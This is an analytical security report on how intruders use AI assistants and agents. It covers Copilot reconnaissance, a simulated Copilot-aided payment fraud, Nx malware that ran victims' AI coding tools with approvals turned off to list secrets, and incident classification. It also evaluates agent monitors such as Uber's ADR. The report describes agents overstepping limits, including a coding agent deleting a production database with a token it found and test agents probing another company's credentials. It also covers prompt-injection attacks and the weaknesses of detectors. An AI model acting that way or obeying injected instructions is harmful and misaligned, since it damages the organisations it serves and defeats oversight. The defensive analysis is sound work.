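Microsoft 365 Copilot mainly makes an intruder faster, because it uses the permissions of whoever has signed in. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (March 2026) describes how an intruder without Copilot browses folders with names like "Finance" or "Legal" and searches the mailbox for words like "password", leaving a record with each file opened. With Copilot, the intruder can ask for the latest financial reports and get a summary drawn from many files.

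Varonis warns that an intruder who searches through Copilot leaves a few queries instead of the usual trail of opened files, and that older monitoring rules may miss them. This is a problem for a company that monitors only file access. But if the company keeps and reads the queries, they could reveal more than the file records. A request to find customers' payment details shows what the intruder wants, while a list of opened spreadsheets may not.

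Varonis sees oversharing as the underlying weakness. Companies leave old folders open to all staff, and the risk has been partly hidden because those folders are hard to find. The clerk in the example may know about only 2,000 of the 20,000 files she can open, but Copilot can search them all. Turning Copilot off would therefore leave the main problem in place, while removing unnecessary permissions would limit an intruder with or without Copilot. Varonis sells software that removes such permissions, but the annual *Digital Defense Report* from Microsoft (2026), which sells Copilot, also advises companies to reduce oversharing.

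The warning cites no case of an intruder using Copilot this way. Varonis expects criminals to charge more for stolen accounts that include Copilot, but the advertisements it reproduces offer ordinary account access. LMG Security's short video *Microsoft 365 Credential Theft Attacks* describes intruders as already using Copilot, but its summary names no victim.

Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a more detailed demonstration, a controlled test in which the email security company's researchers started with access to an employee's mailbox. They had Copilot create a rule that hid sign-in alerts, work out who ran the company, and draft a message to the chief executive in the employee's style. A link in the message led through a server that captured the chief executive's signed-in session, which let the researchers bypass the second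 login factor.

In the chief executive's mailbox, Copilot listed upcoming payments within seconds, including a $247,500 transfer awaiting final approval. The researchers used Copilot to write to the finance team with new bank details, and in the simulation the team sent the money to the attackers. A forwarding rule kept the team's replies from reaching the chief executive.

In this test, the intruder gained wider access by taking over the account of the chief executive, who could see more than the first employee. Copilot helped prepare that second takeover, but its own permissions did not extend the intruder's access. Barracuda likewise concludes that assistants add speed and scale but no new privileges.

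The demonstration shows that Copilot can help with most steps of a payment fraud. Barracuda did not publish a comparison with the same attack done by hand, so the demonstration does not show how much time Copilot saves. A simulation also cannot show how often real executives would click the link or real finance teams would change the bank details. Criminals committed this kind of fraud long before AI assistants, and calling the payee on a number already on file before changing bank details still works against it.

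### The Nx malware and developers' AI tools

The best measurement of what an intruder gains from a victim's AI tools comes from malware that spread through Nx in August 2025. Nx is a tool for building software and is installed about 6 million times a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) reports that attackers stole the token Nx's makers used to publish new versions, then released malicious versions that were available for four hours on 26 August.

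The malware copied credentials from developers' computers and posted them in public GitHub repositories under the victims' accounts. It also looked for three AI coding tools: Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If one was installed, the malware ran it with its approval steps turned off and prompted it to list files that might contain secrets. The malware then uploaded files from the list.

Because the stolen data was public, security companies could measure how much the AI tools contributed. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found that the malware tried to use AI tools on 366 systems and that 95 of them, about 26 per cent, produced the requested list. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the AI step got data out in under a quarter of cases. That step yielded more than 20,000 files but fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, compared with more than 2,000 leaked in the whole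 attack.

The step failed partly because some tools had no credit left or were not set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default folder limits blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files. Wiz's earlier post, *s1ngularity*, reported that the AI activity had succeeded in "hundreds of cases". That fits the later count of 250 cases in which files leaked, but most of those leaks probably contained nothing useful to a thief.

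A more basic reason is that the AI tools gave the malware no additional access. The malware was already running with the developer's permissions and could collect tokens from their usual locations without help. An AI tool is more useful for finding secrets in unexpected places. Wiz suggests that it may also help malware avoid detection, but make it less reliable because more things can go wrong.

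These figures describe the tools of August 2025. Current models are much better at searching a computer but may also be better at recognising theft, so the share could now be higher or lower. The refusals helped, but a company should not rely on them, since assistants on other machines complied with the same request.

The worst damage came later, when attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public, which did not require the victims' AI tools. Wiz counted more than 6,700 such repositories and GitGuardian counted 10,767. They contained tens of thousands of further secrets.

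### From one developer's token to a whole cloud

One Nx victim lost control of its cloud environment within 72 hours. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the case, which Mandiant investigated. An employee's code editor updated an Nx plugin, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub token. Intruders used the token to get into the company's code repositories and then its automated build system, which tests and releases software. That system had such broad rights in the company's Amazon cloud that the intruders could create a new administrator role. They copied stored data and destroyed some production systems.

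The AI tool's part in this is easy to overstate. The report's text describes the malware's use of the tool as an "attempt" to search the computer, while its diagram shows AI helping to identify the files of interest. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report 13 H1 2026 Is Out* (2026) quotes a summary line with a stronger claim, that attackers used language models to automate credential theft and gain full control of the cloud. The more modest wording is probably right, because Wiz found that the malware extracted GitHub tokens directly.

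The build system is more relevant to amplification than the AI tool is. It was ordinary automation, but like the agent in the invented example, it had far more authority than the developer whose token triggered it. The case is good evidence that a service account with broad permissions can turn one stolen credential into a much larger breach. An AI agent with the same permissions would create the same danger, and might be easier to misuse because it takes requests in plain language.

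### Storm-2949 and a breach without an assistant

In May 2026 Microsoft described a breach in which intruders it calls Storm-2949 spread from a few employees' accounts through much of an organisation's cloud. Its detailed report does not mention an AI assistant, so the case gives an idea of how much damage stolen accounts can do without one.

The intruders probably posed as IT support. They started a password reset for an employee, persuaded the employee to approve the security prompts, and registered their own device as the second login factor. They did this to several people, including IT staff and senior leaders. They used a short program to list the organisation's users and applications through Microsoft Graph, an interface that lets software query Microsoft's cloud services. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues,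 2026) describes a later campaign that used Graph for the same purpose.

In one case, the intruders downloaded thousands of files from OneDrive in a single action. They also took over an account with full rights to a key vault, a store for passwords and other secrets, and read dozens of secrets in four minutes. Microsoft believes these included credentials for the organisation's main production application, from which the intruders then copied sensitive data. They kept downloading data from other storage for several days.

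Copilot could have saved the intruders some time, for example when they searched for documents about remote access. But they could already copy files in bulk, and limited permissions seem to have held them back more than slow searching. They repeated the theft in every account they took over, probably because each account could open different folders. They also tried to add their own credentials to an application's account, which would have let them keep access without the employees' accounts, but they lacked the permissions. A virtual machine they controlled could not read the key vault either.

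An assistant limited to the employees' permissions would not have removed any of these obstacles, but an agent with its own account and broad permissions might have. Skilled intruders therefore probably gain more from wider access than from speed. An ordinary assistant may help less skilled intruders more, because it can supply some of the knowledge they lack. Barracuda makes this point about the hidden inbox rule, which Copilot can create for someone who doesn't know where to find the setting.

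### How well documented amplification is

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an intruder using Copilot or a similar office assistant in a stolen account to find and steal company data. Varonis has warned of this, and Barracuda has demonstrated how it could be done. In the Nx attack, malware is confirmed to have used victims' AI tools, but these were coding tools on developers' computers and contributed little to the attack. For agents that have their own accounts with broader access, the danger follows from how permissions work, and the Mandiant case confirms it for ordinary automation.

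According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), attackers exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025, using malicious prompts to generate commands that stole credentials and cryptocurrency. That description closely fits the Nx malware, which also looked for cryptocurrency wallets, so some of those organisations may be Nx victims. It does not fit an intruder quietly questioning an office assistant, so the figure is a poor guide to how often that happens.

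Intruders can also bring their own AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an intruder broke into an organisation's cloud, set up a group of agents there and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. The case shows that AI can make theft much faster, but the victim's assistant was not the source of that speed. SecurityBrief reports another case from Google, in which an intruder with an exposed GitHub token switched on AI services in the victim's cloud and sought more computing power for their own AI work. This gave the intruder free computing but did not speed up access to the victim's files.

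The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that intruders don't use office assistants. Companies rarely publish how an intruder searched a mailbox, and investigators who look only at file records could miss that the assistant was used. Security Boulevard quotes Google's advice to monitor the use of language models as closely as administrators' command-line tools. For an office assistant, that means checking its record of questions and answers whenever someone takes over an account.

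## How the cases fit the three categories and rival classifications

Six of the ten main incidents fit one of the three categories fairly well. The other four (Meta, Hugging Face, Vercel and SearchLeak) fit badly. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the attack on Lilli were researchers' demonstrations, so their entries list what an attacker could have reached.

| Incident | What started the harm | Whose credential | What was harmed or exposed | Category |
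|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | An agent posted advice without approval, and an employee followed it | The employee's | Company and user data, for about two hours | Internal agent misbehaviour, but borderline |
| PocketOS | A coding agent tried to fix an error by deleting a volume | A PocketOS token the agent found | The live database and its backups | Internal agent misbehaviour |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's test agents went looking for information about their scorer | Hugging Face users' exposed credentials, then production credentials | Private code, credentials and some internal data | Internal for OpenAI, external for Hugging Face |
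| EchoLeak | A stranger's email contained instructions | The employee's permissions, through Copilot | Files and messages that Copilot retrieved | External exploitation |
| SearchLeak | An employee clicked a link containing a prompt | The employee's signed-in session | Email titles, possibly more | External exploitation, but needs a click |
| Instagram | Strangers asked a chatbot for password resets | Meta's own access to accounts | Up to 20,225 people's accounts | External exploitation |
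| Lilli | A security firm's agent found an endpoint with no login | The application's own database access | Chat messages and possibly the assistant's instructions | External exploitation |
| Salesloft Drift | An intruder stole a chat agent's tokens | Tokens that customers had granted to Drift | Customer records and the secrets in them | External exploitation |
| Vercel | An intruder took over an employee's Google account | The employee's, apparently through a token held by Context.ai | Customers' credentials | Human compromise, with amplification |
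| Nx | Malware ran on developers' computers | The developers' own | Secrets and private code | Human compromise, with slight amplification |

### The four poor fits

Meta's incident began with the agent's post, but an employee made the change that exposed the data. A company that looked only at the category might restrict the agent and leave its own rules for widening access unchanged.

The Hugging Face break-in falls into a different category for each of the two companies, so a count of incidents could include it twice. This matters less to responders, because each company had its own job to do.

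External exploitation is the better label for SearchLeak, although the case comes close to human compromise because the prompt ran in the employee's signed-in session. The attacker controlled only one request and never held the session itself, so signing the employee out would not have removed the flaw, and Microsoft had to repair its own service. The attack resembles cross-site request forgery, in which a link or page makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor did not intend. Web developers also fix that flaw on the website.

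The category of the Vercel breach depends on which stage and which victim one considers. If Hudson Rock is right about the infected computer, the breach started as human compromise at Context.ai. The theft of tokens from Context.ai's cloud looks like external exploitation, much like the theft at Drift. At Vercel, an intruder took over an employee's account. Vercel's customers suffered an ordinary supplier breach, which fits none of the three categories.

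Most of these disputes can be settled by classifying each incident from one organisation's position, starting from the first harmful event inside its own accounts, agents or software. The Vercel breach is then human compromise for Vercel, and the Drift thefts are external exploitation for Drift's customers, because the intruder used an application's tokens rather than a person's account. This distinction is clear but slightly artificial, since the urgent task in both cases was to revoke tokens that a vendor had lost.

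### Whether the categories mix different questions

A more serious objection is that the three categories are based on different criteria. "Internal" describes whose agent it is, "external" describes the actor, and "human compromise" describes the way in, so a case can fit more than one category. For example, an intruder who steals a clerk's session and asks the company's invoice agent to make a payment is an outsider who came in through a person's account and used the company's own agent.

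A cleaner scheme would record the actor, the way in and the agent involved as separate facts. It would cover the dishonest employee, whom the three categories leave out, and could record that no agent is known to have acted at Vercel. It would also be harder to use in a hurry, because three kinds of actor, four ways in and three answers about the agent would already make 36 combinations. For a public database of incidents, the extra effort is worthwhile. Riggs and colleagues found that respondents to NIST's request wanted the government to help organisations share information, and shared records are of limited use if "internal" means something different in each.

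The best defence of the three categories is that a company can use them to decide who must respond and what to shut off first, as in the three versions of the invoice agent's payment. In a large company, different teams often run the agent, maintain the software and manage sign-ins, and calling the wrong team first gives the harm more time to spread.

This defence works for PocketOS, Instagram and Nx but not for Meta, which urgently needed to reverse the change in access. Switching off the agent would have protected nothing. The defence also assumes that responders know the category, but at first they may know only that a payment looks strange or a database is missing. Hugging Face did not know for a week whose agents had attacked it. Responders who are unsure should stop the task, revoke the agent's credentials and end the user's sessions, then work out which of these steps were needed.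 The categories are therefore useful for planning a response but a poor basis for statistics.

### EchoLeak under rival schemes

EchoLeak is a good case for comparing other classifications because several mention it by name. Calling it external exploitation correctly implies that resetting the employee's password would not help. But the label leaves out the faulty link filter and the Teams service that let the data out.

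NIST's January 2026 request for information covers three risks: attacks through the data a model reads or trains on, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models. EchoLeak's email used indirect prompt injection, which NIST gives as an example of the first risk. But the request excludes systems that retrieve documents to answer questions and do not act autonomously, so Copilot, as EchoLeak attacked it, may fall outside its scope.

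NIST also sets aside risks that agents share with other software, such as authentication flaws. That is reasonable for an agency that already publishes guidance on ordinary software, but it leaves out stolen human accounts, Instagram's missing check and the SQL injection at McKinsey. A company that used NIST's three risks as a complete list would miss much of what went wrong in these cases.

The March 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues sorts attackers by their access at the time of the attack. An external adversary can only change material that the agent may read. A user-level adversary can put text into the agent's input, and an internal adversary can reach components such as the agent's model or memory. This use of "internal" differs from that in internal agent misbehaviour, which involves no attacker.

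EchoLeak's attacker was external in this sense, but SearchLeak's was closer to user-level, because the link put the attacker's text where the employee's own request belonged. The scheme therefore separates two attacks that the category "external exploitation" groups together. It is less useful for distinguishing between people, since an intruder in an employee's account and a stranger chatting with Instagram's support bot both have user-level access. PocketOS had no attacker to classify, although Kim and colleagues list model mistakes as a separate risk.

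A third approach sorts cases by what goes wrong in the agent. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, released a similar list for agents in December 2025, crediting more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) places EchoLeak under "Agent Goal Hijack". That label describes the instructions in the email well but again leaves out how the data escaped.

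The Meta incident fits best in the OWASP list, whose "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" category covers confident explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions, although "exploitation" suggests an attacker. The list also has a separate category for supply-chain attacks, such as the backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that the backdoored version was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available in March 2026. The "external exploitation" category would group that attack with a sentence planted in an email, though the two need very different defences.

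The ten OWASP categories overlap. Under the definitions in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the PocketOS case could count as tool misuse, because the token was too powerful, or as identity abuse, because the agent reused a credential meant for something else. It could also join the Replit deletion under "Rogue Agents", which Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate with misalignment and concealment, although the agents in both cases may simply have made a mistake.

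*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) sorts incidents by the damage to the organisation that deploys the agent. Its eight categories include leaked credentials, destroyed assets and "unauthorized autonomy", in which an agent takes a consequential action without the confirmation it needs. This scheme, too, mixes criteria, since EchoLeak would count as privacy exposure because of what the attacker could take and as exfiltration through tools because of how the data would leave.

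Zhang and Jiang cite the Meta incident as a real case, but their summary leaves out the employee and attributes the exposure to the agent's post. The omission matters under their own definitions: harm is "direct" if the agent is its immediate cause and "indirect" if an adversary manipulated the agent. At Meta, the immediate cause was the employee's change and there was no adversary, so the incident fits neither definition. The scheme also excludes Hugging Face as a victim, because the company did not deploy the agents that attacked it.

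Cisco Duo's *Agentic AI security* treats misconfiguration as a separate category, alongside unpredictable execution and malicious attacks. It counts EchoLeak as an attack and says the agent was not over-privileged. The principle of least privilege makes that doubtful, because Copilot could combine a stranger's email with confidential files to answer a single question. PocketOS would fit both misconfiguration, because the token was too broad, and unpredictable execution, because the agent made an unexpected choice.

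Still, a misconfiguration category is useful before anything has gone wrong. Cisco Duo describes an agent that starts with read-only access to Salesforce and, over eight months, gains permission to change records, then export them, then use the whole API. Each step makes sense, but nobody reviews the combined access. An auditor looking for misconfiguration could find this problem, whereas a classification based on what starts the harm does not apply until the harm has started.

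*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and gives each family of threats several labels: the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates, and the types of agent on which researchers have tested it. It does not divide threats into internal and external. EchoLeak would span at least two families, one for injected instructions and one for leaked data. These labels describe more of the attack than any single category does.

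The labels do not record the order of events, however, so the same ones could describe an injected email that led to a leak or a leak that helped someone write a convincing injection. A responder needs to know which came first. Baek and colleagues also looked closely at 22 experimental studies that had released code or other materials and found little on how people supervise agents, so those studies offer little help with a case like Meta's.

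The Vercel breach is harder to classify because no agent is known to have acted. It falls outside NIST's three risks, and Zhang and Jiang's definition requires an action by an agent. OWASP's identity category is closer, but TechRepublic summarizes it as covering agents that misuse or leak inherited access. Baek and colleagues do list token theft and account takeover, and Cisco Duo warns that anyone who holds an agent's token can act as the agent. Of the labels considered here, only "human compromise" refers directly to the employee's account, through which the intruder reached Vercel's systems.

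### Defences and their costs

No single defence covers all three categories well, and every one has a cost.

| Defence | Internal agent misbehaviour | External exploitation | Human compromise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials for one task | Strong | Limits what a manipulated agent can reach | Weak if the intruder can start new tasks | Defining and issuing permissions for every task |
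| Independent approval of irreversible actions | Strong | Strong, except against automatic leaks | Strong if someone else approves | Delay and careless approval |
| Separation of untrusted content | None | Strong against hidden instructions | None | A slower, less capable agent |
| Recoverable backups | Restore lost data | Restore lost data | Restore lost data | Storage and practice restores; no help with leaks |
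| Token revocation | Stops further use of the credential | Stops further use of the credential | Essential | Interrupted work and replacement of credentials |
| Monitoring of action sequences | Useful, often after the event | Useful, often after the event | Useful only if the intruder uses an agent | False alarms, staff time and privacy |

A credential limited to a single task would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. But somebody has to decide what each task needs, and every connected tool has to accept temporary credentials. Cisco Duo cites 2025 research that found 53 per cent of MCP servers relied on long-lived secrets and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. If the limits are too tight, legitimate work stops. OpenAI warns that this can push employees towards tools the company does not control, and advises that agents pause and request more access when a task needs permissions they lack.

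An agent that asks for approval 200 times a day, at 30 seconds per decision, takes up 100 minutes of somebody's time, and that person will probably stop reading the requests long before the end. Kim and colleagues point out that agents can offer an "allow always" option to reduce the number of requests. But choosing it makes the permission permanent, even if the person decided in a hurry.

It is better to ask people to approve only actions that nobody can undo, and to describe those actions properly. OpenAI advises showing the approver the proposed effect, the resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The more actions a company can reverse, the fewer it needs to approve, so a delay on deletions like Railway's also leaves people with fewer requests to review.

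Several designs isolate untrusted content, such as a stranger's email, by splitting the agent in two. One part plans which tools to use without access to the email, while the other reads the email but cannot choose tools. This stops the email from redirecting the plan, but it also makes the agent less useful because some tasks depend on instructions in the email.

Designs that track where data came from also suffer from what Kim and colleagues call label creep. A summary that draws on one untrusted sentence becomes untrusted, and so does everything based on the summary, until the agent can do very little. That may explain why these designs are rare. All six open-source agents that Kim and colleagues examined had some monitoring, but none tracked where data came from. Even perfect tracking would have made no difference at PocketOS, where the agent received no malicious text.

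Backups and token revocation limit the damage after something goes wrong. A company has to practise restoring from its backups. Revoking tokens takes minutes if the company knows where they are, but replacing them can take much longer. Even so, replacing them is probably better than waiting to find out whether anyone has misused them.

### Monitoring a sequence of actions

Some harm is visible only across several steps. In an example from Cisco Duo, an agent reads a database password from a secure store, looks up customers' personal data and uploads a "backup" to cloud storage. The agent has permission for each step, but the steps together amount to data theft. Cisco Duo also describes two agents that kept sending each other work for eleven days and ran up a large bill, although every request succeeded. A spending limit would have been a simpler remedy in the second case.

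Rules for spotting harmful sequences of actions can work well on familiar tools and fail on others. Zhang and Jiang built a system that checks agents' actions with fixed rules and a language model. On 60 scenarios they wrote themselves after tuning the system, adding checks on file contents and sequences of actions raised the share of hijacking attempts it caught from 43 to 93 per cent. The same checks did not improve detection on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, because they looked for system commands and suspicious files, while AgentDojo's attacks used payment and email tools.

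The whole system caught all 176 harmful requests in a benchmark of mostly criminal tasks but only 4 of 27 injection tasks in AgentDojo. A general-purpose language model without the special rules caught about 60 per cent in both benchmarks. Zhang and Jiang conclude that the rules did not carry over to new tools and that the injection tasks were not inherently harder. A company should therefore be wary of a high detection rate measured on tools it does not use.

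The most detailed account of agent monitoring in a working company comes from Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had run there for over ten months, on more than 7,200 computers, and was processing over 10,000 agent sessions a day. A small program reads the records that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code keep on an employee's computer, and uses them to reconstruct the user's request, the model's written reasoning and each tool call. Ordinary security software might show that a program read a login key and then contacted a website, but ADR can also show that the user had asked only for a summary of a support ticket.

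Detection has two stages. The language model GPT-4o first runs a lightweight check and dismisses sessions that look clearly harmless. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, then investigates the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policies.

Before deployment, other agents invent new attacks and try them in a sandbox. The system scores each attack as F = ε × σ × τ^1.2, where ε is how far the attack gets, σ is how harmless it looks and τ is how much damage it could do. The exponent gives damage extra weight. The highest-scoring attacks become the starting point for new variants, and the detector receives guidance on recognising them.

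Li and colleagues compared ADR with three published detectors on 302 tasks based on Uber's experience, of which 42 were malicious.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 42 | False alarms, of 260 | Cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 | 18.5 seconds |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 | 9.2 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 | 9.4 seconds |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 | 93.8 seconds |

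ADR had an advantage because its developers also wrote the benchmark. Its lead was smaller on AgentDojo, which other researchers created. There ADR caught all 38 attacks and ALRPHFS caught 32, each with three false alarms. Both detectors probably have room to improve, since the models they used are now old.

ADR still missed a third of the attacks on Uber's benchmark, partly because the first stage dismissed some of them. When Li and colleagues sent every task to the second stage, ADR caught about 80 per cent of attacks, up from 67, with two false alarms and at $0.031 per task. ADR did worst on attacks that abuse an agent's permissions, catching one of five. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the weakness is worrying because an intruder who uses an employee's agent may also stay within its normal permissions.

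In daily use, Uber's analysts judged 34 per cent of alerts to be real problems, most often exposed credentials. Another 17 per cent were real but harmless, mainly the work of Uber's own security testers, and 49 per cent were false alarms. Li and colleagues say many of the false alarms were cautious responses to long, complicated sessions.

This is consistent with the perfect score on the benchmark. By a standard statistical rule, zero false alarms in 260 harmless tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2 per cent. At 10,000 sessions a day, that could mean more than 100 false alarms. The alerts also cannot show how many attacks went unnoticed.

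If an ordinary session costs as much to check as a benchmark task, Uber would spend about $240 a day, or $88,000 a year, running the models. The analysts' time could easily cost more. Employees also give up some privacy, because Uber keeps the records for 13 months. It removes passwords where it can and lets only security staff see the data, but a large store of employees' requests would still be valuable to an intruder.

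The program is also limited by its speed, because it collects records only once an hour. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and at Uber, credentials had often left the company before anyone saw the alert. Uber therefore added a simple filter that searches each request for text resembling a password or key and can block the request before it reaches the agent. The filter, which does not use a language model, correctly identified 206 credentials and raised six false alarms. It works because many credentials have recognisable patterns, but a mistaken decision to delete a database has no such pattern.

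Monitoring an agent also cannot reveal an attack that involves no agent. The Vercel intruder is not known to have needed an agent to make any decision, although Zenity, which sells such monitoring, claims that every agent threat "becomes real at the decision an agent makes". A company also has to watch its sign-in and token records to detect that kind of theft.
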